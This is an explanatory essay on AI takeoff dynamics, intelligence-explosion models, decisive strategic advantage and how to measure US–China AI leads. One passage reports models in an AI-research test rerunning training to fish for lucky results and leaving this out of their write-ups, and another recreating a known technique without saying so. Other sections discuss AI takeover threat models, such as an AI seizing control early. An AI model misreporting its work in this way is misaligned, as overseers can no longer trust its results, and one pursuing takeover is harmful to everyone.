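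Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought, gives a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If *r* is 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and if it is 3.6, each takes 0.6 times as long. Researchers at Epoch AI earlier estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Such estimates are based on how much software improved for a given amount of research effort in the past, and nobody knows whether the same relationship would hold after AI replaced the researchers.

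The model also assumes that research needs only thinking, but AI research also needs experiments, which use chips. If AI companies had a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers would be waiting to run their experiments. If quadrupling the amount of thinking only doubled the pace of research, *r* would have to be above 2, not 1, for progress to accelerate. With Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2, each doubling would then take about 1.26 times as long as the last, so progress would slow down rather than explode.

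*From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, considers limited computing power, the need for humans in some tasks and the growing difficulty of finding better algorithms, and concludes that none of them is enough to definitively slow progress. This could be right if AI researchers learn to get more from each experiment. But the calculation above shows that a small change can alter the outcome when *r* is close to 1, so the bottlenecks could slow progress without being severe.

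The model also omits physical limits. A given chip can do only so much useful work, however good its software. As software approached that limit, *r* would fall and progress would slow. An intelligence explosion can therefore accelerate only for a time, and the model cannot be used to predict whether it would end with AI slightly better than human researchers or vastly better.

### Thorstad's objections

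Thorstad criticizes a version of the explosion called the *singularity hypothesis*, which holds that growth in AI's general intelligence will keep accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and controls humanity's future. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI could reach human level and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. The claims about this growth are extreme. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level within 18 months, and then becomes infinite.

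Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, because fast growth often slows down. In 1960 a well-known model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but population growth slowed.

One reason to expect the same of AI is that ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and chips kept improving at the old pace only because research increased enormously. But diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion. In the simple model, ideas get harder to find whatever the value of *r*, and progress still accelerates if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

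Thorstad's example fits this reply. Research effort grew eighteen-fold over 43 years, which is about four doublings. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the same period, so *r* was roughly 5. If machines had been doing that research, and if their research ability had grown in line with the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated. The second condition is a strong assumption, however, and Thorstad has a separate argument against it.

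According to that argument, intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The largest chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction.

Whether a gain is linear depends partly on the scale. In the Elo rating system for chess, a 400-point advantage means odds of about ten to one and an 800-point advantage about a hundred to one, so ratings that rise linearly correspond to odds that rise exponentially. The feedback loop could also run on a growing number of equally capable AI researchers, without AI becoming more intelligent in proportion to its computing power. But a million copies of a good researcher are not the same as a mind a million times more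 intelligent, so an argument that the feedback loop would occur doesn't by itself show that it would lead to superintelligence.

Thorstad also expects progress to slow because of bottlenecks and physical limits. Hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which people can't suddenly build thousands of times faster. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are strong arguments against rapid gains in hardware, but weaker ones against gains in software, which could continue on existing chips.

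Bostrom's main argument for an explosion is that the speed of progress equals the quality-weighted effort that people and AI put into improving AI, divided by how hard AI is to improve. He gives several reasons why improvement might stay easy. For example, if the first human-level AI were a computer copy of a human brain, developers could soon simplify it so that it ran faster. Thorstad agrees that they could, but sees no reason to think the gains would be large or lasting enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom concedes that improvements to such copies might soon bring diminishing returns.

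Thorstad makes a good case that nobody has shown growth would continue through many orders of magnitude. But much of AI strategy depends only on a short burst of rapid progress. If AI research went ten times as fast for just two years, it would make twenty years of progress at the old pace, enough to overwhelm most plans. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not be a serious obstacle to research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". The objections are therefore much weaker against a short explosion than against the singularity hypothesis.

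### Software, chip technology and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. AI could improve the software it runs on, design better chips, or build and run the factories that make chips. The three types of explosion differ in how many of these loops they involve.

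| Type | What AI improves | Main source of delay | Where power would probably lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | Experiments and training runs | One company or country |
| Chip technology | Software and chip designs | Manufacturing the new chips, which takes months | A few companies and countries in the chip supply chain |
| Chip production | Software, chip designs and the number of chips | Building factories and power stations, which takes years | Many countries and industries |

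Even if software alone is not enough for an explosion, the other two types remain possible. In a software explosion, as in the calculation about experiments, AI researchers compete for a fixed number of chips. If AI also makes more and better chips, computing power grows along with the number of researchers, which eases the shortage. Davidson and colleagues expect these broader explosions to start more gradually but think they could eventually become very fast.

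The three kinds of intelligence explosion would give governments very different amounts of warning. A software explosion could happen inside a company's existing data centers, possibly without anyone outside the company knowing. A chip technology explosion would be harder to hide because the company would need outside manufacturers to make its designs. An explosion in chip production would involve mines, factories and power stations, which are visible from satellites and usually need approval from local authorities.

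The type of explosion would probably also affect who leads. A software explosion would favour whichever company already had the best models and the most chips. A country with weaker models but a great capacity to build factories would have a better chance in an explosion that depended on chip production. The effect of restricting a rival's access to chips therefore depends on the type of explosion. The restrictions would matter a great deal if a software explosion came soon, but over a decade they might encourage the rival to build its own chip industry.

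### Claims that the explosion has begun

In August 2026 Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collected statements from the heads of AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI said "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk said much the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautiously placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity. Axios defines the singularity as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. By that definition, the claim is only that AI has started to help speed up its own development. This is a much weaker claim than the singularity hypothesis that Thorstad criticises, though both use the same word. The article also notes that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived, because people still choose research goals, check results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

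There is little doubt that AI helps with AI development. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software. In the second quarter, the typical engineer contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

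The best evidence on how much this speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On those figures, AI adds roughly 0.7 years of progress at the old pace to every calendar year.

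That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared.

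Public evidence contradicts the claim that AI does nearly all AI research. Epoch AI tested the claim by asking whether models could match a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which an AI model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the human paper or had internet access, and each had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results itself.

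GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The figure is 35% on a more generous assessment, but its technique made training much slower, and part of the apparent improvement came from outside the task's scope. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would make their techniques look better. Fable 5 described this in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned it only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left it out of its write-up. People would therefore have to check every result, which reduces the time such models can save.

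Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating the human technique, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to recreate it and gave up after several failed experiments. Even these models could not fully match the original result, so carrying out ideas is an obstacle as well as coming up with them.

An experiment at Anthropic had a much more impressive result. A team of Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible performance in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Neither experiment is enough to judge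 how good AI is at research in general, because each covers a single problem. Epoch AI's result also applies only to public models, and companies often have better unreleased ones.

The claim that progress will keep accelerating is harder to test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. But one doubling of the pace of research is not enough to determine *r*. Much of the speed-up so far could come from AI taking over tasks that people used to do, and those gains end when no such tasks are left. Only then would progress depend entirely on whether better AI finds improvements faster than they get harder to find.

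Better evidence would be a series of speed-ups, each coming sooner than the last, while the supply of chips stayed about the same. Researchers may struggle to collect it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

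## Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014, p. 78), Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* (DSA) as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" the holder "to achieve complete world domination". People apply the term to companies and states as well as to AI systems acting for themselves.

Bostrom connects this idea with the *singleton*, which *Superintelligence* defines as a world order with "only one effective agency" at the highest level of decision-making. An AI with a DSA could form a singleton, but either can exist without the other. The holder of a DSA might choose not to use it, and states could create a singleton by agreeing to a world government, even if none of them could have conquered the rest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the formation of a singleton as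 a move from anarchy to hierarchy. In international relations, anarchy means that no authority stands above states. The hierarchy need not be oppressive, since a singleton could prevent wars and otherwise leave people alone.

### What the definition leaves open

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that the concept was "underspecified" and conflated several different things. Bostrom's wording doesn't specify how long the advantage has to last, what losses the holder may bear, or how certain success has to be. It also leaves unclear how to compare the holder with its opponents, and whether an advantage counts if the holder would never use it.

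Whether a technology gives a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) depends on who the opponents are and who holds it. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that AI that gave the United States or China a DSA might not give one to Somalia, because it might rely on things that only a superpower has.

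*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a strict definition of DSA from a forthcoming work by Coates, which requires that the holder be able to get the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. The paper later suggests that America's rivals might expect an American DSA to be only temporary, which is impossible under that definition. People seem to use the term both for a position that nobody can take away and for an opportunity that will pass if the holder doesn't seize it.

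Whether an actor has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) depends just as much on how much harm it would accept. Mateusz writes that people who want to race for advanced AI have in mind an advantage that would let the United States impose its values on other countries "with acceptable moral costs". Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the extreme case of a weapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few. A terrorist group might accept that as a way to rule the world, but a democracy would not, so the weapon could give a DSA only to the terrorist group.

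Bostrom's word "enable" could mean a guarantee of success or only a good chance. Kokotajlo requires less than certainty, since he allows that the holder of a DSA might try to take over the world and fail through bad luck. The holder might also not know it has a DSA. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who gave the interview with Winter-Levy, asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. If the claim were correct and the president doubted it, the president might have a DSA without knowing it.

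Bostrom keeps the ability to dominate separate from the willingness to do it. Pimpale combines them, defining a DSA as the ability and "plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. The reason is that an option nobody would take hardly counts. This makes sense for forecasting, but it means that an arsenal could stop being a DSA because an election changed a country's intentions. Rivals may also give in to a threat that the holder would never have carried out. It is clearer to ask about ability and willingness separately.

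Pimpale's definition also requires much less than conquest. A treaty that set up a joint AI project and severely punished countries that broke away would give a DSA to the countries leading the project, even without any fighting.

### Destruction, catastrophe and lasting control

An actor that can destroy the world may still be unable to rule it. The United States and Russia can each devastate the other and much of the rest of the world, but neither can dictate to the other. An AI that wiped out humanity and itself in the same attack would not gain control over anyone.

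In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) proposes a separate term for this danger, *major strategic advantage*, meaning an advantage "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". A catastrophe here is serious harm on a global scale with at least ten million deaths. This threshold is far lower than the one for a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala notes that someone with ordinary human intelligence could start a third world war if they could order the use of a nuclear power's arsenal.

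The distinction matters because an AI might act long before it could be confident of taking over. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance next year, but a rival AI is 90% likely to act first if it waits. Waiting reduces its chance to 6% (0.1 × 0.6), so it does better to act now. It might also want only enough freedom to protect itself against other AIs. Sotala imagines many weak AIs making such attempts, with most failing and some killing huge numbers of people. Evidence that no AI will have a DSA for years is therefore not evidence that AI won't cause a catastrophe before then.

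A DSA does not guarantee lasting control either. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues point out that the winner of an AI race may not stay stable, since whoever controls the AI could use it to overthrow the government. One of the country's own engineers could do this even after the country had defeated every foreign rival.

### The argument that one actor would rule

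Amadori and colleagues call the belief that the first superintelligence would give its owner a DSA the "dominance doctrine". With the steps written out, the case for a single ruler is:

1. One actor has the most capable AI.
2. Its lead is long compared with the duration of takeoff.
3. Greater capability gives it military or political control over everyone else.
4. It uses that control.

Therefore one actor rules the world.

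An actor whose long lead gives it enough control to rule the world has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), whether or not it chooses to rule. Someone who thinks each of the four steps in the argument for an AI takeover is 80% likely, given the earlier ones, should put the chance that the whole argument is right at 41% (0.8⁴). AI could still take power in another way, for example if many systems formed a coalition.

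Mateusz divides the debate differently, because people who want the United States to race for advanced AI often treat several claims as one. They need to show that AI could in principle give a superpower a DSA, that the United States could get such AI soon enough to justify the investment, that American dominance would be good, and that racing is still the best policy once China has reacted to it. A person can accept the first claim and reject the rest.

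### Theft and the length of the lead

Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect even a small lead to grow once AI does AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner considers it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Amadori and colleagues, quotes this remark.

Whether a lead in software grows depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the feedback model of the previous section, two projects that have equal numbers of chips and share nothing stay the same number of months apart. The leader's relative advantage in software grows only if *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research, is above 1. If *r* is 0.5 and a project is one year ahead with software twice as good as its rival's, its software is only 11% better eight years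 later.

Real projects also lose secrets. Miles Brundage, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), cites a RAND finding that leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers. He therefore expects other countries to stay close behind. That could be enough to prevent a DSA. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a very advanced AI might give a DSA over rivals with today's systems but not over rivals with only slightly worse systems.

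Stealing a model doesn't by itself let a rival catch up with the leader, though. Brundage adds that rivals would still need enough computing power to adapt and run what they stole. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still didn't have a bomb until four years after the United States did. In a takeoff of a few weeks, a stolen model would be out of date almost immediately, so a rival would have to keep stealing. Espionage is a much stronger reason to doubt a DSA if takeoff lasts for years.

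### Kokotajlo's argument about slow takeoff

Many people think that only a fast takeoff could produce a DSA. They argue that in a slow one, the leader would always have close competitors who could combine against it. Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, and still put the chance that one project could take over the world at 30% or more.

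Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He suggests that in a dogfight against planes thirty years older, only a shortage of ammunition would have limited the newer ones. He estimates that the Germany of 1939 would have been about a ten-to-one favourite against the entire world of 1910. One critic replied that Germany's forces depended on trade and supplies that the world of 1910 could not have provided. But if Kokotajlo is right that a thirty-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead would be enough if progress were ten times faster, and a lead of about four months if it were a hundred times faster.

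Kokotajlo thought an AI project could plausibly get that far ahead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. It would then have more ideas to work with than any rival, even if the rest of the world together made far more discoveries than it did.

He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that in this argument he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a rival gains ten ideas a year, a project that is 30 ideas ahead has a three-year lead. If everyone's progress then becomes ten times as fast, the rival can gain 30 ideas in less than four months, and the leader needs 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

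Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. Similarly, if each project relies only on its own discoveries, a three-year lead remains three years throughout the acceleration, and eventually equals thirty years of progress at the old speed. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The leader still gets slightly further ahead in ideas, but its lead in time shrinks greatly. The argument therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from work that its rivals can't use.

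Kokotajlo accepted that his original argument was wrong but still considers a DSA possible in a slow takeoff. He guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain one. A reader added that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which won't speed up as much as technology, so secrets may be easier to keep than in past periods of rapid progress. Kokotajlo agreed, but didn't know whether this would be enough to make up for the shrinking lead.

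Size is another obstacle. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's chapter on DSA, Paul Christiano argues that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times as productive would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%, he says, but only if its assets suddenly became far more valuable and others hadn't expected it. He accepts that a major country could pull ahead technologically and win a war. Kokotajlo replies that a company would not have to fight a country if it could gain control of the government through lobbying and activism.

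Kokotajlo sees a precedent in the European conquests of the 16th century. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually commanded about a thousand Europeans, had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. About 98% of Cortés's army were native allies. By analogy, an AI might advise one side in a human war and be in charge at the end of it. Critics point to the diseases the Spaniards brought, but Kokotajlo answers that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success.

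These cases are good evidence that a conqueror need not be stronger than everyone else combined, but weak evidence for a DSA, because the conquests were regional and relied on local divisions. Spain and Portugal had European rivals with similar weapons, and neither came close to ruling the world. An article from the Modern War Institute quotes a report in which a country with the only superintelligence is "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". The comparison assumes rivals are as far behind as the Aztecs were, which is the point in dispute.

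### From capability to control

The political scientist James Fearon, also writing for Perry World House, argues that a country with AGI would still be vulnerable to nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, a country that weak would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. If a larger population and greater wealth no longer give a country control over a nuclear state, superior AI may not either.

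To get round this, the leader would have to prevent retaliation. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines a DSA as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think this would be extremely hard because the attacker could not test its plan on the real target and would have almost no room for error. Even if an attack destroyed 90% of an arsenal, the rival could retaliate with the other 10%. Rivals would also take countermeasures, often without needing the best AI.

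What counts as unacceptable damage is a political question. Some strategists see a vast difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, while others think either loss would make victory meaningless. The two groups could agree on what an AI can do and still disagree about whether its owner has a DSA.

The main reply to the nuclear objection is that deterrence has depended on rivals having time to adapt. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, Cold War rivals could protect their ability to retaliate because military technology advanced slowly, but AI that automated military research might put one country decades ahead. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, likewise thinks a large AI lead could change the balance. Winter-Levy accepts part of this. He thinks the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage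 faster than rivals can adapt, and that a very fast takeoff could create dangerous periods in which it does. But he expects governments and armed forces to take much longer to adopt a breakthrough than AI takes to produce it.

Physical production causes a similar delay. Fearon notes that a brilliant weapon design is useless until people have built the factories, set up production and made thousands of decisions about how the armed forces will use it. If takeoff is so fast that rivals have no time to protect themselves, the leader may have no time to build anything. This problem is smaller for hacking or persuasion, which need little new equipment, and AI could speed up construction. But anyone who predicts a DSA within weeks has to explain how the leader would overcome the shortage of factories.

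Even complete military superiority may not bring political control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. Mateusz adds the example of North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal whose people have stone-age technology but have violently driven off outsiders. These examples show how hard it is to govern people who resist when there are limits to what the stronger side will sacrifice. They are less relevant if domination means only stopping rivals. The United States could not choose Afghanistan's government, but it could easily have prevented the Taliban from developing advanced AI, which is all Pimpale's first definition requires.

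### Whether the leader would use it

Fear of war, public opinion and moral limits might prevent a government from using a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom argues in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* that many such restraints need not apply to AI. People are reluctant to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI without that caution might accept far worse odds. If it valued world domination a thousand times as much as its present position, even a 1% chance of success would be worth the risk of losing everything.

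Human restraint may not last either. Patell and Guest warn that a country's intentions can change because its leaders change or because dominance has become achievable. A promise made beforehand might not hold if the gains from breaking it far exceeded any penalty. Amadori and colleagues' point about coups also implies that the person who decides might not be the head of government.

Kokotajlo suggests a milder use, in which a human project with a DSA might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects instead of taking over the world. Whether this counts as restraint depends on the definition of using a DSA, which for Pimpale means stopping everyone else's projects.

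### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Several hawks, including senior officers, called for a preventive war, but according to Pimpale the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. The temptation lasted into the 1950s, because the Soviet Union at first had few ways to deliver its bombs. Dwight Eisenhower rejected such a war because it would kill too many people, saying "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

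Whether an attack in the 1940s would have led to world domination is uncertain. One commenter on Grace's post thought the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and then built more bombs while its enemy was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. It also had good air defences by 1945 and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group within it would have found it hard to do the same.

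The United States also tried diplomacy, proposing international control of atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan. According to Dialogue Review, the plan collapsed when Stalin realised that America's allies could easily outvote his own. A monopoly on the bomb was therefore not enough to get Soviet consent to an American-led order, at least without a threat of attack.

| Definition of a DSA | Did the United States have one in 1945–1949? | What decides it |
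|---|---|---|
| Enough advantages for complete world domination (Bostrom) | Uncertain | Whether it would have won the war and then controlled everyone else |
| Control across all levers of power, indefinitely (Patell and Guest) | Probably not | The monopoly lasted four years, so only a successful attack could have made its position permanent |
| Power to impose its values at an acceptable moral cost (Mateusz) | No | The expected number of deaths |
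| Ability and political will to halt rivals' technology (Pimpale) | No | American leaders were unwilling |
| Ability to disarm all nuclear rivals without unacceptable damage (Pimpale) | Arguably yes | There were no other nuclear arsenals to disarm |

The "yes" in the last row shows that this definition was made for a world with several nuclear powers. It leaves out the Soviet army, which was the main danger to American aims in the 1940s. A major strategic advantage in Sotala's sense is easier to judge. The United States very probably had one, and the Soviet Union probably did too, because a new war in Europe could have killed ten million people.

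The United States therefore had a DSA that it declined to use only if the term covers an ability to dominate even when success is doubtful and the losses would be appalling. People often cite the case as evidence that a state with overwhelming power might hold back, but if the United States had no DSA, its restraint doesn't show how a state with one would behave. And if American leaders held back because of the losses a war would bring, AI that made domination possible with few losses would remove that restraint.

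## What it means for a state or company to be ahead in AI

Few AI policies depend on anyone being able to dominate the world. Most aim at something less than a decisive strategic advantage, such as a *lead*, victory in a *race* or a *first-mover advantage*. A lead means being ahead at a given moment, while a first-mover advantage is a benefit of having been first that lasts after rivals catch up. "Dominance" can mean anything from a large market share to military supremacy. In 2019 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, described a Chinese ambition of "achieving dominance in AI", which meant more competitive industries and a stronger military, far short of ruling other countries.

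Who is ahead also depends on what people compare. A country might have the best model, the most computing power, the most research, the widest use of AI in its economy or the most effective military use of AI, and the same country may not lead on all five.

### Models and computing power

The United States has the best models, but the size of its lead depends on how it is measured. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang wrote in November 2026 that American companies were six to nine months ahead. Stanford University's annual AI report, which Futurism quotes, put the lead at 2.7% in March. That figure comes from Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two unnamed models. The percentage means little because the zero point of Arena's ratings is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, a 2.7% lead on a rating of 1,500 would shrink to 1.6%, even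 though the models were the same. The lead is about 40 points, which means that users prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons.

Observers disagree on whether the gap is growing. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers.

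America's lead in computing power is much larger. Wang estimates that America has about seven times as much as China, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. Parrack argues that this gives America room to slow its AI research for the sake of safety. A pause could use up a lead that consisted only of a few months of research, but a leading American company also has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good, which is roughly what one would expect if quadrupling computing power doubled the pace of research. America could also run about nine times as many AI workers. If each country used an amount equal to half of China's computing power for research, America would have 17 times as much left as China for everything else.

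National totals can be misleading, however. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the computing power of a single project is what counts. In its scenario, America has five times as much computing power as China but divides it among many companies. Google and China each have about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, so a Chinese project that pooled all of the country's computing power could match Google. Parrack's argument is therefore stronger for the number of AI workers, which depends on the national total, than for the speed of research.

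### Research, economic use and military use

Research output seems easy to count, but the result depends on what counts as AI. Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020), in *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, compared regions by their share of the 1% of AI articles that other researchers cited most. To identify AI articles, they trained a language model on the subject labels that scientists give their own papers. By this method China overtook the European Union in 2015 and the United States in 2018, but the dates varied by field:

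| Field | China passed the EU | China passed the US |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 2015 | 2018 |
| Computer vision | 2014 | 2017 |
| Robotics | 2017 | 2019 |
| Language processing | 2019 | Not by 2019 |

Murdick and colleagues then compared their method with a keyword search and with a method from the publisher Elsevier. Of all the articles identified, 19% appeared in all three lists. The overlap could not have exceeded 62%, because the longest list had 1.73 million articles and the shortest had 1.08 million. Even so, 19% is very low for three attempts to identify the same field.

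The Allen Institute for AI had projected that China would not pass the United States until 2025, seven years later than Murdick and colleagues found. The dates differed partly because the two groups defined AI differently, but also because they assigned some articles to different countries and handled ties in citation counts differently. The study by Murdick and colleagues shows that reasonable choices like these can together change which country looks ahead, but its data end in 2019, so it does not show who leads now. According to Pantheon Insights, a newsletter, China produces more AI publications and patents than any other country, while American work receives more of the high-impact citations.

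China's strongest claim to a lead is in industry. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that China continues to install more industrial robots than America. Robot installations are a rough measure of AI use, since many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need little AI, and they leave out AI used in offices.

Military use is harder to compare because armed forces keep much of it secret, and better technology does not guarantee better use. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) gives the example of radar. Germany had an early lead over Britain, but its navy did not share its work with the air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them but no fighters took off. Britain had less advanced radar but built it into a working air defence system.

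| Measure | Evidence | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Best released model | Lead of six to nine months, or 2.7% on Arena in March 2026 | United States |
| Computing power | Seven to nine times as much as China | United States |
| Research output | China has more publications and patents, America more high-impact citations | Depends on the count |
| Use across the economy | China installs more industrial robots | China, on this narrow measure |
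| Military use | Mostly secret | Unclear |

An overall ranking of countries in AI depends on how much weight each category gets. In 2019 the Center for Data Innovation ranked the United States first because it led in four of six categories, which were talent, research, development and hardware. China led in the other two, adoption and data. Someone who gave those two more than half the total weight could have ranked China first using the same evidence.

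Companies can also choose the measure that suits them. A company with the best model may have fewer users than one with a cheaper model, and public rankings leave out unreleased models. In a paper on the year 2028, Anthropic describes a lead for democracies in model intelligence, adoption and global distribution. It recommends tighter controls on China's access to chips, which would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

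### Strategic assets

Governments often call a technology "strategic" when they mean only that it is important. Ding and Dafoe reserve the word for assets that need attention from the highest levels of the state, and express the test as a formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on others, so the company or military branch making the decision invests too little or takes too much risk. Nationalization here means the degree to which the externality affects one nation more than its rivals, not public ownership.

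Because the three factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns are important to every army, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so governments can rely on ordinary purchasing. Basic science benefits many people who did not pay for it, but rivals can read the same papers.

Ding and Dafoe describe three sources of externalities. *Cumulative* advantages keep newcomers out, as with aircraft engines, where experience and high research costs protect the leading firms. *Infrastructure* benefits spread through the economy, as those of railways did. *Dependency* leaves a country exposed if a supplier cuts it off, as when Britain's blockade in the First World War kept Chilean nitrates from German explosives factories. Dependencies can be easy to miss. In 1988 the American clothing company Avtex announced it was closing, and defence officials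 discovered that nobody else made the rayon fibres they needed for missiles and rockets.

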